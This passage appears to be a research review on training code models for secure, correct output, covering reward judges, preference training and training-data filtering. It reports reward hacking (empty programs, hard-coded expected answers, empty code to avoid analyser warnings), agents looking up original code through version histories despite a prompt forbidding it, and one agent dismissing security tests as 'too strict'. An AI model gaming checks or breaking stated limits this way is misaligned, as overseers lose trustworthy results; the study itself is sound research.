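Preference training makes a model write more of whatever its judge rewards. If the judge never checks for SQL injection, a query built by joining strings scores as well as one that uses bound parameters, so training does not favour the safe version. The choice of judge therefore matters at least as much as the choice of training method.

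### What different judges miss

Code that only looks right usually fails when it is run against tests, but a model trained to pass tests can learn to exploit whatever they leave out. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used tests to train models in OCaml, Fortran and three other languages that are scarce in public code. They tried giving some reward to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong output, and to programs that passed only the tests shown in the task. Models tended to exploit both rewards, for example by submitting empty programs or hard-coding the expected answers and calling the result a "draft answer". The researchers settled on rewarding only programs that passed every test.

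Security tests can also reject secure code. Programmers often write a security test together with a fix, and the test may require a detail of that fix. For example, one program might keep unauthorised visitors off a web page by redirecting them, and another by refusing the request. Both are secure, but a test that checks for a redirect rejects the second. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write security tests that check whether an attack succeeds, wherever the program places its defence. On 2,450 working solutions, these tests wrongly rejected 2.8% of the secure ones, compared with 16.7% for programmers' own tests. Both sets of tests caught more than 98% of the vulnerable solutions.

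Static analysers need no new tests for each task, but they recognise only the flaws their rules cover, and an empty program passes. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model initially rewarded only for code without warnings learned to submit empty code or comments. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with preference training, which could produce code so garbled that an analyser might pass it as secure.

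Unlike many analysers, a learned reward model can judge code fragments that do not compile. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was trained on collections of known vulnerabilities and is told which type of weakness to look for. Averaged over four benchmarks, it caught 81% of the vulnerable code, but only 59% of its warnings were correct. GPT-4.1 caught 76%, and 59% of its warnings were also correct.

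The training experiments on secure code have relied on automated judges. People could also choose between programs, but their approval might not help much. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people who leave the programming to an agent check whether the software works and rarely read the code. Training on their approval would reward insecure programs as long as they worked.

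### False acceptances when good code is rare

Even a fairly accurate judge can approve mostly bad code if good code is rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs and 2% of them are good. A judge that accepts 90% of good programs and 5% of bad ones accepts 180 good programs and 490 bad ones, so only 27% of the accepted programs are good. Accepting every good program would raise that share only to 29%, while accepting only 0.5% of bad programs would raise it to 79%.

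A model fine-tuned on the accepted programs would learn to reproduce this mixture. With reinforcement learning, the result depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random, so that the judge would usually reject a bad program on a second try, good programs receive an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.05. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, the theoretical optimum is then 99% good code.

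But a test or an analyser usually gives the same result for the same program. If it always passes one type of bad program, such as the lookup that deletes quote marks and then joins strings, that type gets the same reward as good code. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio, so the share of good code could not rise above 27% however weak the penalty. Best-of-*n* has the same limit because it also chooses among the programs that pass.

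The same tests can therefore be reliable for one model and unreliable for another. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 26% of the working solutions were secure. At that rate, about 95% of the solutions that passed the programmers' tests were secure, as were 96% of those that passed the new tests. If only 2% of the working solutions had been secure, the same error rates would have reduced those shares to 50% and 59%.

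These error rates may also be too low, because Wang and colleagues took a verdict as correct whenever the two sets of tests agreed. The tests agreed on 93% of solutions, and a solution with a flaw that both missed counted as secure. False rejections can also leave no secure solution to reward. Of 183 tasks with at least one secure solution, the programmers' tests rejected every secure solution on 33, and the new tests did so on four.

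### Training on secure examples

Before researchers tried preference training, they fine-tuned models on secure code. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tunes a model on ordinary programming exercises together with security fixes from public projects. It trains the model to write the fixed code and makes it less likely to write the vulnerable code.

Later comparisons suggest that this training can harm a strong model. Wu, Du and colleagues found that SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's first-attempt success on an extended version of HumanEval from 26.0% to 34.9% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 79.9% to 62.1%. The training exercises may have been better than CodeLlama's usual code but worse than Qwen's.

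Saqib and colleagues generated new examples instead of collecting them from public projects. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of 534 known security problems and, in each prompt, asked it to write a task with an insecure and a secure solution. This produced nearly 10,000 pairs of Python solutions. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, found flaws in 37.4% of the supposedly secure solutions. After GPT-4o revised its code once in response to the warnings, this fell to 12.7%. Two more rounds lowered it to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated, and a model trained on that code did slightly worse on both security and correctness.

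The researchers first fine-tuned StarCoder2-7B on the secure solutions, then applied preference training on the pairs. The table shows how many of the model's programs had at least one warning on a security benchmark, and how many ordinary HumanEval problems it solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Insecure programs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 42.1% |
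| Secure solutions | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Secure solutions, then DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Secure solutions, then localised preference training | 11.4% | 38.9% |

DPO did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning here. Saqib and colleagues attribute this to how little the two programs in a pair differ. The two versions of `find_user` differ only in the line that sends the query, but standard preference training compares the probabilities of the whole programs. Their localised method applies the preference loss only to the tokens that differ and continues ordinary next-token training on the rest. When they applied the preference loss to all tokens again, the insecure share returned to 32.0%. When they instead dropped the next-token training, the insecure share fell to 8.0%, lower than with the full localised method, but the model solved only 27.4% of the ordinary problems.

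Some models wrote more secure code but solved fewer problems. Compared with fine-tuning alone, localised training cut the insecure share of Mistral-7B's code from 27.4% to 14.7%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. Some of the trained models' programs had extra error handling or replaced simple library functions with more complicated ones.

The training carried over to new types of weakness. Saqib and colleagues removed every pair whose type of weakness appeared in two of their benchmarks and retrained StarCoder2-7B. On the first benchmark, 16.6% of its programs were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on all the pairs. This is better evidence of transfer than the earlier results on summaries because it concerns code. However, the researchers used CodeQL and Bandit both to help create the training data and to grade the results. The security benchmarks also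 had no functional tests, so some programs without warnings may not have worked.

### Preferences for correct and readable code

In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) applied preference training to five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several solutions to a task, and they paired one that passed its tests with one that failed. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO and with BoNBoN, which teaches a model to imitate the results of best-of-*n* sampling. For models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, correctness and efficiency scores rose by an average of 4.9%. Scores for non-functional qualities, assigned by another language model, rose by 10.6%. These qualities included readability, complexity and style, but not security.

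Both figures are relative gains, and results differed widely between models. After DPO, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B improved from 5.42 to 6.53 out of 10 on the non-functional qualities, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stayed at about 7.6 and CodeLlama-7B fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The largest reported gain, 75% for CodeLlama's base model, was a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. The pairs may also have had little to do with readability or style, since the paper describes different prompts for each quality but no separate judge of which solution was more readable.

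DPO's effect on correctness depended on the starting model. It raised the HumanEval score of Llama 3's base model from 37.2% to 53.0%, but lowered the score of the version Meta had already fine-tuned from 61.0% to 56.1%. Preference training mostly gave the base model abilities that the other version had already gained from ordinary fine-tuning.

A master's thesis, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), combines this study with one that changed only the prompts. Automatically improved prompts and a technique for keeping the model's attention on the security requirements raised security scores by 20% to 33% when models had ten attempts per task. The models could evidently write more secure code without being changed.

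### Rewarding security and function together

Yao and colleagues responded to the empty programs with REAL, a method that runs functional tests and a static analyser on each program and averages the two results. A working but insecure `find_user` scores 0.5, as does a safe function that returns nothing. A program scores 1 only if it works and has no warnings, and −1 if it fails to run.

For injection flaws, the analyser traces whether text from the user can reach a database call without a safeguard such as a bound parameter. For maintainability, MyPy checks whether Python code declares its data types and uses them consistently. The table shows how many of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs passed both the functional tests and the analyser.

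| Training | Mixed security tasks | Database queries | Algorithm problems with type checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning on good solutions | 46.3% | 72.9% | 46.6% |
| Reward for tests only | 28.7% | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Reward for analyser only | 28.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| Both rewards (REAL) | 61.6% | 85.9% | 62.0% |

The tests-only reward made code for the database tasks much less secure. The number of correct programs rose from 55 to 74 out of 85, but the number without a security warning fell from 75 to 5. The two smaller versions of the model showed the same pattern, so the result was probably not due to chance. In theory, the ratio of insecure to secure queries would have stayed the same if both had earned equal rewards. Perhaps joining strings made complicated queries easier to get right, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

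The effect was much weaker on the mixed security tasks, where the tests-only reward lowered the share of programs without warnings from 39% to 35%. But the share that passed both checks more than doubled, because the model wrote many more working programs.

REAL's results need some caution because the same analyser was used to reward the models and to evaluate them, so any insecure pattern it fails to flag counts as a success. The same problem affects Yao and colleagues' finding that analyser rewards work better than rewards from security tests. The type checks measure only a small part of maintainability, since a function with clear types can still be long and deeply nested.

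SecCoderX, the method of Wu, Du and colleagues, uses no functional tests during training. It compares each new program with the one the model generated for the same task before training. The reward is highest if the learned judge detects no vulnerability and the program keeps roughly the original length and structure. A secure program with almost the same structure scores about 8, an insecure one of the same length scores 2, and an empty one that the judge labels secure scores −3. This blocks the shortcut that Yao and colleagues encountered, but it also discourages large corrections when the original program was wrong.

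Wu, Du and colleagues measured the share of tasks with secure code, giving less credit to programs that worked only partly. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this score rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, averaged over two benchmarks. The paper reports this as a relative gain of about 10%, which is 3.4 percentage points in absolute terms. The gain was only 1.4 points on CWEval, the benchmark with functional tests. On the other benchmark, a language model judged whether the programs worked.

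The learned judge contributed despite its many false warnings. Training raised the average share of secure programs by 6.5 points, and removing the judge's reward eliminated 6.0 points of that gain. A judge can still be useful when many of its verdicts are wrong if it gives secure code a higher reward on average.

### DPO or reinforcement learning?

Wu, Du and colleagues report the comparison most favourable to reinforcement learning. They also tested ProSec, a 2024 method that applies preference training to a fixed set of vulnerable and corrected programs. ProSec lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's combined score to 20.5%, while SecCoderX raised it to 35.8%. After ProSec, the model wrote secure code about as often as before (48.3% of the time, up from 47.6%), but its score for working code fell from 57% to 37%. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B got worse at writing both secure code and working code.

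The two methods also used different data and judges, and only SecCoderX explicitly rewarded preserving the original program, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from drawing fresh programs during training. One reason for doubt is that Saqib and colleagues greatly improved on DPO with the same fixed pairs by changing which tokens the loss covered. Yao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning but not with DPO. At 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did better on all three sets of tasks, but at 0.5 billion, fine-tuning did better on the mixed security tasks (45.7% to 39.6%).

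A controlled test of DPO against reinforcement learning would use the same starting model, tasks and judge for both, and count refusals separately. Patir and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning for safety can conflate refusing a request with writing secure code.

### Training agents to write secure code

Wang and colleagues extended the approach from short programs to whole projects. They chose projects in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. They removed the affected feature from each one and asked agents to rebuild it from a description that did not mention the security risk. The resulting 679 tasks are in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript and cover 177 types of weakness.

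To get useful scores, Wang and colleagues first had to stop agents from looking up the answer. In a trial on an existing benchmark, agents with access to the projects' version histories and the internet found and used the original code in 16% of 5,174 runs, although the prompt forbade it. One model did so in 40% of its runs. Training on rewards from such runs could teach an agent to search the history instead of writing secure code. The team removed the histories and leftover copies of the code, and blocked internet access.

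They then used tests to select runs in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had written working and secure code, and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on those runs. This is ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, which they leave for future work.

On 186 Python tasks, the share of programs that worked rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from 2.1% (four tasks) to 5.9% (eleven tasks). Most of the second increase came from writing more programs that worked. If the proportion of working programs that were secure had stayed the same, the share would still have reached 4.6%. On 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose from zero to seven.

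Training on runs chosen by programmers' tests gave smaller gains, with 4.8% of the Python programs both working and secure. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to better tests, but their method also supplied more tasks, because many projects had no security tests of their own. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of more accurate tests from the effect of more training data.

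### How secure is code from current agents?

The Last Secure Code Benchmark tests finished products, regardless of how their developers trained them. Wu, Ge and colleagues built it from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability has three tasks, which require an agent to complete a function, write whole files and rebuild a larger part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. The instructions describe only what the software should do. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether a real attack succeeds.

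The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of working and secure code, at 25.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%. Wang and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol on their Python tasks, where 84.4% of its programs worked and 21.5% were also secure.

Every task comes from code where programmers once left a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured large projects and fixes that touched many lines. These scores therefore do not mean that three quarters of all code by these agents is insecure.

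Agents did best where the necessary check was close to the code they were writing. Their code worked and was secure in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, where the fix might be to check a length, and in 24% of attempts at injection tasks. They succeeded in under 3% of attempts when the program had to refuse requests to certain network addresses or withhold private information. These safeguards often depend on a policy that the instructions didn't mention. Training with a judge that rewards checks such as binding a parameter would not necessarily teach a model to recognise these policies.

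An agent can work carefully and still miss a security flaw. In one failed attempt, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java feature that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It compiled the code, wrote its own tests and fixed a problem with corrupt files. The result passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a setting that let an attacker create arbitrary Java objects. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting.

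Many failures did not come from a lack of ability. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four of the models with one sentence added to each task asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

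The share of working programs changed by only a few points. GPT-5.6 Sol's initial failures on the tasks it solved only after the reminder look like misalignment under the Codex paper's definition, assuming its users would want secure code without having to ask. But more than half of its attempts still failed with the reminder, which helped little with private information or network requests. The model may have failed in these remaining cases because it didn't recognise the danger, and selecting among its usual outputs may not correct that.

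### Bad data or bad rewards?

A low security score on a finished model doesn't show whether the insecure code comes from the pre-training data or from later rewards. Suppose a base model usually builds database queries by joining strings because public code does. If developers then reward only working code, joined strings and bound parameters may earn the same reward, leaving the habit in place. Another base model might usually bind parameters but lose the habit when rewarded only for passing tests, as Qwen2.5-Coder did on Yao and colleagues' database tasks. The two finished models could have the same score, but better pre-training data would help the first and a better reward would help the second.

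Wu, Ge and colleagues found signs of both problems when security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. This suggests that the training data is responsible, although a reward for security might have suppressed this behavior. Kimi-K3 tended to do only what the instructions spelled out, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes wrote that "the test is too strict". Training on functional tests might produce this behavior, but a model could also learn it from programmers who did the same.

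The researchers suggest that the current focus on training agents to pass tests could explain why they secure code mainly as a side effect of writing it well. Their benchmark cannot test this explanation, because it includes neither the base models nor versions trained with different rewards. The gains from a security reminder show that a model can write safer code, but not which stage of training made less secure code its default.

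Yao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of rewards, because they started from the same model each time and changed only what they rewarded. Their results show that a reward that ignores security can make a small model's code much less secure, but they don't show that this happened to any of the six agents. To measure the effect of the data as well, researchers would need to pre-train models on different code, train them with the same rewards, and test the security of their output before and after the reward training.

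## What does filtering the training data change?

Filtering changes the mixture of code before a model learns it. Suppose again that 80% of the database lookups in public code join strings and 20% bind parameters. If a filter removes nine in ten of the joined lookups and none of the others, 71% of the remaining lookups are safe, and a model that matches its data will write the safe version 71% of the time. In general, filtering multiplies the odds of good code by

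share of good code kept / share of bad code kept

Raising the safe version from 2% to 95% multiplies its odds by 931, so a filter that kept all the good code could miss only one in 931 unsafe lookups.

Few developers design their filters with this in mind. They mostly want higher scores on short programming problems. Several of the usual filtering steps treat both versions of `find_user` alike.

### Duplicates and file shape

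*OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for two code models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first removed duplicates, which are common because programmers copy whole projects. About three quarters of the files they collected were exact copies of others, though another passage in the paper gives a figure above 90%. Training counts every copy as a separate example, so a carelessly written file copied into a thousand projects has as much weight as a thousand different files.

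Finding near-copies takes more work. The method, MinHash, cuts each file into overlapping five-word sequences, applies 2,048 random functions to them and records the smallest value each function produces. For any one function, the chance that two files share the same smallest value is *s*, the proportion of their combined sequences that appear in both. OpenCoder's developers group the values into 16 bands of 128 and match two files if at least one whole band agrees, which happens with probability

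1 − (1 − *s*¹²⁸)¹⁶

This is 2% for files that are 95% alike, 71% at 98% and 99% at 99%.

Near-duplicate removal compares files by their five-word sequences, and a one-word bug fix changes five of them. In a file with about a thousand sequences, the buggy and corrected versions are 99% alike, so the method will almost certainly keep only one. OpenCoder chooses which to keep by GitHub stars and how recently the file changed, and the second criterion favours the corrected version. In a file with only a hundred sequences, the two versions are about 90% alike and both stay. The removal of buggy versions from longer files may partly explain why Jahanshahi and Mockus found known bugs in about 3% of The Stack v2 but only 1.5% of the edition without near-duplicates.

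Removing copies seems to do little harm. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each for one pass through their Python code. They removed duplicate files for one version and only duplicate projects for the other. The first version had a third as much text (32.7 billion tokens against 99.5 billion), yet it solved more problems on two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (18.9% against 17.0%) and MBPP (19.4% against 13.6%).

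More than 130 rules then remove files with an unusual shape. One rule discards a file if over 40% of its characters are hexadecimal digits, which suggests data rather than a program. Others discard a Python file if more than 30% of its lines are imports, or if it has more than one function for every five lines. The last rule would remove a file containing only the three-line function `find_user`, whichever way the function built the query.

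To set each threshold, the researchers examined files that only the rule in question would remove. They did not measure each rule's effect on a trained model because that would have required too many resources. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later compared whole collections by training copies of one 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens from each. The average score on HumanEval, MBPP and stricter versions of both was 25.2% with OpenCoder's data and 17.8% with The Stack v2. The rules may explain only part of the gap, since OpenCoder's data also includes web pages about code and files from other sources.

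### Popularity as a sign of quality

*SantaCoder* (Allal and colleagues, 2023) found that selecting training code by the number of stars GitHub users had given each project made a model worse, even though it seems reasonable to expect popular projects to contain better code.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on all their data and the other only on files from projects with at least five stars. The second model did worse on HumanEval, although its training loss was lower. They think the filter made the code less varied, which would make it easier to predict but less useful to learn from. They also found plenty of well-structured code among the files the star filter had discarded.

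### What static analysis removes

The simplest form of static analysis checks whether a file is valid code. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) tried to compile 41 million Python files from The Stack v2 and discarded the 10% that failed. They then ran Pylint, an analyser that deducts points for likely errors and poor style, and dropped another third. Training on the remaining code raised a model's HumanEval score by one or two percentage points.

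In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) also measured flaws in the code their models wrote. They took 4,413,130 Python functions with English descriptions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and checked them with the analyser Semgrep. Of its 686 rules, 582 concern security. Semgrep found flaws in 4.98% of the functions, and another 0.84% were not valid Python. About half of the flaws were lapses in good practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding. A fifth of the flawed functions had a security problem, and SQL injection was among the most common.

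The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on all the functions and another on the 4,156,154 that passed. Each model then wrote 551,641 new functions from descriptions. The warning counts in the table are calculated from the paper's totals and percentages.

| | Before fine-tuning | All functions | Cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flaw | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
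| Invalid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Maintainability warnings | 27,800 | 47,900 | 13,800 |
| Good-practice warnings | 28,600 | 18,400 | 4,600 |
| Security warnings | 5,100 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| Correctness warnings | 1,100 | 1,900 | 1,300 |

Cleaning the fine-tuning data reduced the share of flawed functions in the model's output by nearly two thirds. The one-point difference on HumanEval could easily be due to chance. The two models' training data differed only in the removed functions, so the result is controlled evidence that ordinary flawed code in fine-tuning data makes a model write more flawed code. The earlier evidence on security was mostly correlational.

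Security warnings fell by 45%, which is less than the overall figure. Maintainability warnings fell by 71% and good-practice warnings by 75%. Correctness warnings fell by a third but were still slightly more common than before fine-tuning.

### Why flaws remained after cleaning

Semgrep had removed every function it would count as flawed from the training data, so a model that matched the cleaned data perfectly would have written no flawed ones. The 2.16% of functions that were still flawed are probably due partly to pre-training. DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, and it wrote flawed functions 7.09% of the time before Improta and colleagues fine-tuned it. One pass through cleaned examples may have reduced this tendency without removing it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers cleaned the pre-training data too.

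Other flaws may be the model's own mistakes. After fine-tuning on all the functions, the model often left out the parentheses that call a method, or wrote `if` statements whose branches did the same thing. Improta and colleagues say these faults are rare in human code. But maintainability warnings fell sharply after cleaning, so the examples in the data seem to have contributed to these faults.

Some tasks may also have required code that Semgrep flags. For example, a function that must return an MD5 checksum has to use MD5, an outdated way to compute a short fingerprint of data. But one task required only a "hashed column", and there the model trained on all the functions used MD5, while the other used the safer SHA-256.

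The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the training data and to look for flaws in the output, so the true share of flawed output could be higher than 2.16% if Semgrep's rules miss some flaws. When they checked 400 of its warnings by hand, 97.75% were correct.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a smaller experiment that included a task much like `find_user`. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on 113,811 Python functions and another on the 106,846 of those that Bandit did not flag. They gave both models five prompts, three times each, but the repeated attempts produced identical code.

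On three prompts, neither model wrote anything usable. One answer repeated the same two lines 54 times. On another prompt, both models read data from a file safely. Their answers differed in security only on the prompt that asked them to check whether a user existed in a database. The model trained on all the functions put the username directly into the query, while the model trained on the filtered set used placeholders. Both answers needed repairs, and the safer one repeated its search condition many times. Filtering is meant to produce this kind of improvement, but a single query is very weak evidence that it did so here.

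### Quality scores from another model

Rules and analysers can accept code that is plainly wrong. *Seed-Coder* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which presents a family of code models from ByteDance, gives the example of a neat, well-commented function that describes the temperature in words. It should print "Freezing" below zero, but it checks for a temperature both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible.

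The developers therefore had a language model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rate 222,066 of the files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They trained a smaller model to predict these ratings, applied it to all their GitHub code and discarded about the lowest-scoring 10%. The smaller model's predictions differed from the original ratings by 0.91 points on average. According to a graph in the paper, a model trained on the filtered code did better on benchmarks than one trained on data filtered only by minimal rules.

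The criteria in the rating prompt include reasonable comments, good names and functions that are not too long. The prompt mentions logical errors once and never mentions security. The two versions of `find_user` have the same names and structure, so they would probably get similar ratings.

A similar scorer for web pages favoured tidy formatting. It gave high scores to documentation and online shops but low scores to discussion forums, even when they contained useful material. The developers had to correct for this to keep the collection balanced.

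Other tests suggest that scoring code for general quality adds little. Fujii and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate files that had already passed Pylint, and removing the low-rated files improved HumanEval scores by less than one point. Tu and colleagues compared several ways of selecting Python files, using the same 1-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens each time.

| Selection | Average score |
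|---|---|
| Rules and duplicate removal only | 25.2% |
| Quality score | 24.0% |
| Algorithmic relevance | 37.1% |
| Relevance and quality | 36.8% |
| Relevance, with unsuitable files removed | 38.3% |
| All three criteria | 43.1% |

Filtering by the quality score alone added nothing, and it had little chance to help because 92% of the files passed the threshold. The score added nearly five points after unsuitable files, such as generated code, were removed. This difference is hard to interpret, and some of it may be random variation between training runs.

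Relevance made a much larger difference. A file counted as relevant if it contained problem-solving logic that a reader could follow without opening other files. HumanEval and MBPP consist of small, self-contained problems, so the filter may help mainly by selecting code that resembles these benchmarks. Across 11 programming languages, the full selection kept 12% of files. A filter like this could discard most database lookups, both safe and unsafe, without lowering the benchmark scores.

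### Rewriting weak files

A developer can have a language model improve a weak file instead of discarding it. Fujii and colleagues did this to the Python files that passed their first two filters to create the SwallowCode collection. Llama-3.3-70B first rewrote each file to follow Google's Python style guide, with clear names, type hints and descriptions of what functions do. The model then made the code self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial scripts into more useful examples.

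They tested each stage by continuing to train Llama-3.1-8B on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. The style rewrite raised HumanEval scores by seven to nine points, and the second rewrite raised them by another five or six. Rewriting took only 22% more computation than having the same model rate the files, which had raised scores by less than a point. The final model scored 17 points higher than one trained on Stack-Edu, a collection of code selected for its educational value.

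Some of this gain may come from the larger model that rewrote the code. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on code that a model almost nine times its size had improved, so the experiment does not separate the effect of tidier code from the effect of learning from a stronger model.

Better style also doesn't make a query safe. A rewrite of the unsafe `find_user` might look like this:

```python
def find_user_by_name(cursor: Cursor, name: str) -> list[tuple]:
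    """Return all users with the given name."""
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function is easier to read, but the same attack still works. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that insecure patterns may remain in their collection.

The new function name could also cause problems. After the style rewrite, the model's MBPP score fell by about ten points because the benchmark's tests call functions by unconventional names and the model used more standard ones. The researchers dropped MBPP from their evaluation, arguing that these mismatches hid the model's real ability. But in an existing project, other files may call `find_user` by its old name, and renaming it would break those calls.

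How much rewriting helps also depends on what the rewritten code replaces. Tu and colleagues replaced half of the training data with a later version of SwallowCode. The average score rose from 25.2% to 32.2% when the original data was unselected code, but fell slightly, from 43.1% to 42.0%, when it was their selected algorithmic code.

### From phi-1 to later collections

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for training on a small amount of clean code. It introduced phi-1, a model trained on code selected for educational value and on textbook material and exercises generated by a language model.

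Later developers adopted the method but used it more sparingly. For OpenCoder, Huang and colleagues based their filtering rules partly on phi-1's idea that good code is self-contained and has a clear logical structure. They also generated exercises and textbook passages, but these made up less than 4% of the 100 billion tokens in the final stage of training. About 84% came from the ordinary filtered collection, to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. When they left out the generated material and a set of algorithmic files, the model's HumanEval score dropped considerably.

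Tu and colleagues compared textbook-style generation with rewriting, using synthetic code for half of the training data and selected natural code for the rest. The average score was 43.1% with natural code alone, 43.9% with textbook material and 45.9% with rewritten code. A method that turned each existing program into an exercise with a solution reached 46.4%. On this evidence, the textbook approach adds less than one point to data that is already well selected.

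### Correctness and maintainability

The techniques that most improve correctness may not improve maintainability. In *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of improving fine-tuning data, using four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Cleaning removed code that failed tests or had serious Semgrep warnings. Selection kept the 20% of examples with the most consistent style. Refactoring tidied the code automatically, augmentation added altered copies with the same behavior, and synthesis replaced solutions with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash that passed the tests.

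The table gives simple averages of the paper's results on three benchmarks. Higher is better in every column. The Pylint score runs from 0 to 10 and the maintainability index from 0 to 100.

| Fine-tuning data | Problems solved | Pylint score | Maintainability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0% | 4.5 | 64.9 |
| Augmentation | 18.4% | 5.1 | 62.1 |
| Cleaning | 19.2% | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| Selection | 20.0% | 5.1 | 70.6 |
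| Refactoring | 19.6% | 4.9 | 68.0 |
| Synthesis | 23.0% | 5.2 | 61.8 |

Synthesis improved correctness most, probably because the small models were learning from a much stronger one. The gains from cleaning were small and uneven. On one benchmark, the average rose from 6.36% to 6.97%, less than one extra problem per model out of 122. Selection did surprisingly well on MBPP, where it kept only about 75 of the 374 training examples but raised the average from 39.0% to 41.5%.

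The maintainability index is a rough measure that depends heavily on length:

100 × (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) / 171

Here *L* is the number of lines, *C* counts the possible paths through the program, and *V* measures its size in symbols. If both *L* and *V* grow by 28%, the index falls by about three points, as much as it did with synthesis. The added length could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the longer programs were no harder to change. The index also covers programs that don't work, so a short wrong answer can score well.

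The benefits of the techniques did not add up when combined, and no pair consistently helped models solve more problems than synthesis alone. Synthesis with refactoring came closest and also had the strongest effect on the Pylint score. Pairs drawn from cleaning, selection and refactoring raised the maintainability index by about 6% to 10%. Developers may therefore have to trade off correctness against maintainability, although the study did not test larger models or training from scratch.

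### What filtering costs

Removing only the code that an analyser flags shrinks a dataset slightly. Improta and colleagues removed 6% of their functions this way, as did Xia and Alalfi. Stricter selection removes far more, so a developer who wants to train on the same number of tokens must repeat the remaining code. OpenCoder's larger model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens from a collection of 960 billion, or about two and a half passes. SwallowCode contains 16.1 billion tokens, so training on a trillion tokens of code would take about 62 passes.

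The experiments on SwallowCode do not measure the harm from repeating data, because each run used about 8 billion tokens of code and never repeated a file. A small, clean collection can give excellent results in a short run but be too small for a long one. If filtering is too strict, a long run has to repeat files, which is one of the problems developers remove duplicates to avoid.

Filtering can reduce the variety of the training data, as the star filter suggests, and rewriting all the code in one style could do the same. A loss of variety is harder to measure than a loss of volume. Filtering also removes examples of common mistakes. *Seed-Coder* kept some of this information by training its model on 74 million recorded changes to projects, including bug fixes. The model received the old code and a description of the change, and had to predict the new code.

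Even the strictest filter leaves in flaws that its rules don't cover. An analyser is unlikely to detect a missing permission check, such as the one in the OpenEMR task, when the requirement for it is in another file. A function with that flaw may be valid, tidy and free of warnings, so it would pass through most of these pipelines and could even be used as an example of good code.

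## Is it better to remove bad code or to keep it and label it?

A model that had never seen a query built by joining strings would be unlikely to write one, but it might also fail to recognize the problem when shown one. Programmers also ask assistants to review and repair code, which is why Rafailov and colleagues wanted an assistant to understand common mistakes. The simplest way to teach a model about mistakes is to keep examples of them in the training data. Conditional training keeps these examples and labels them as bad.

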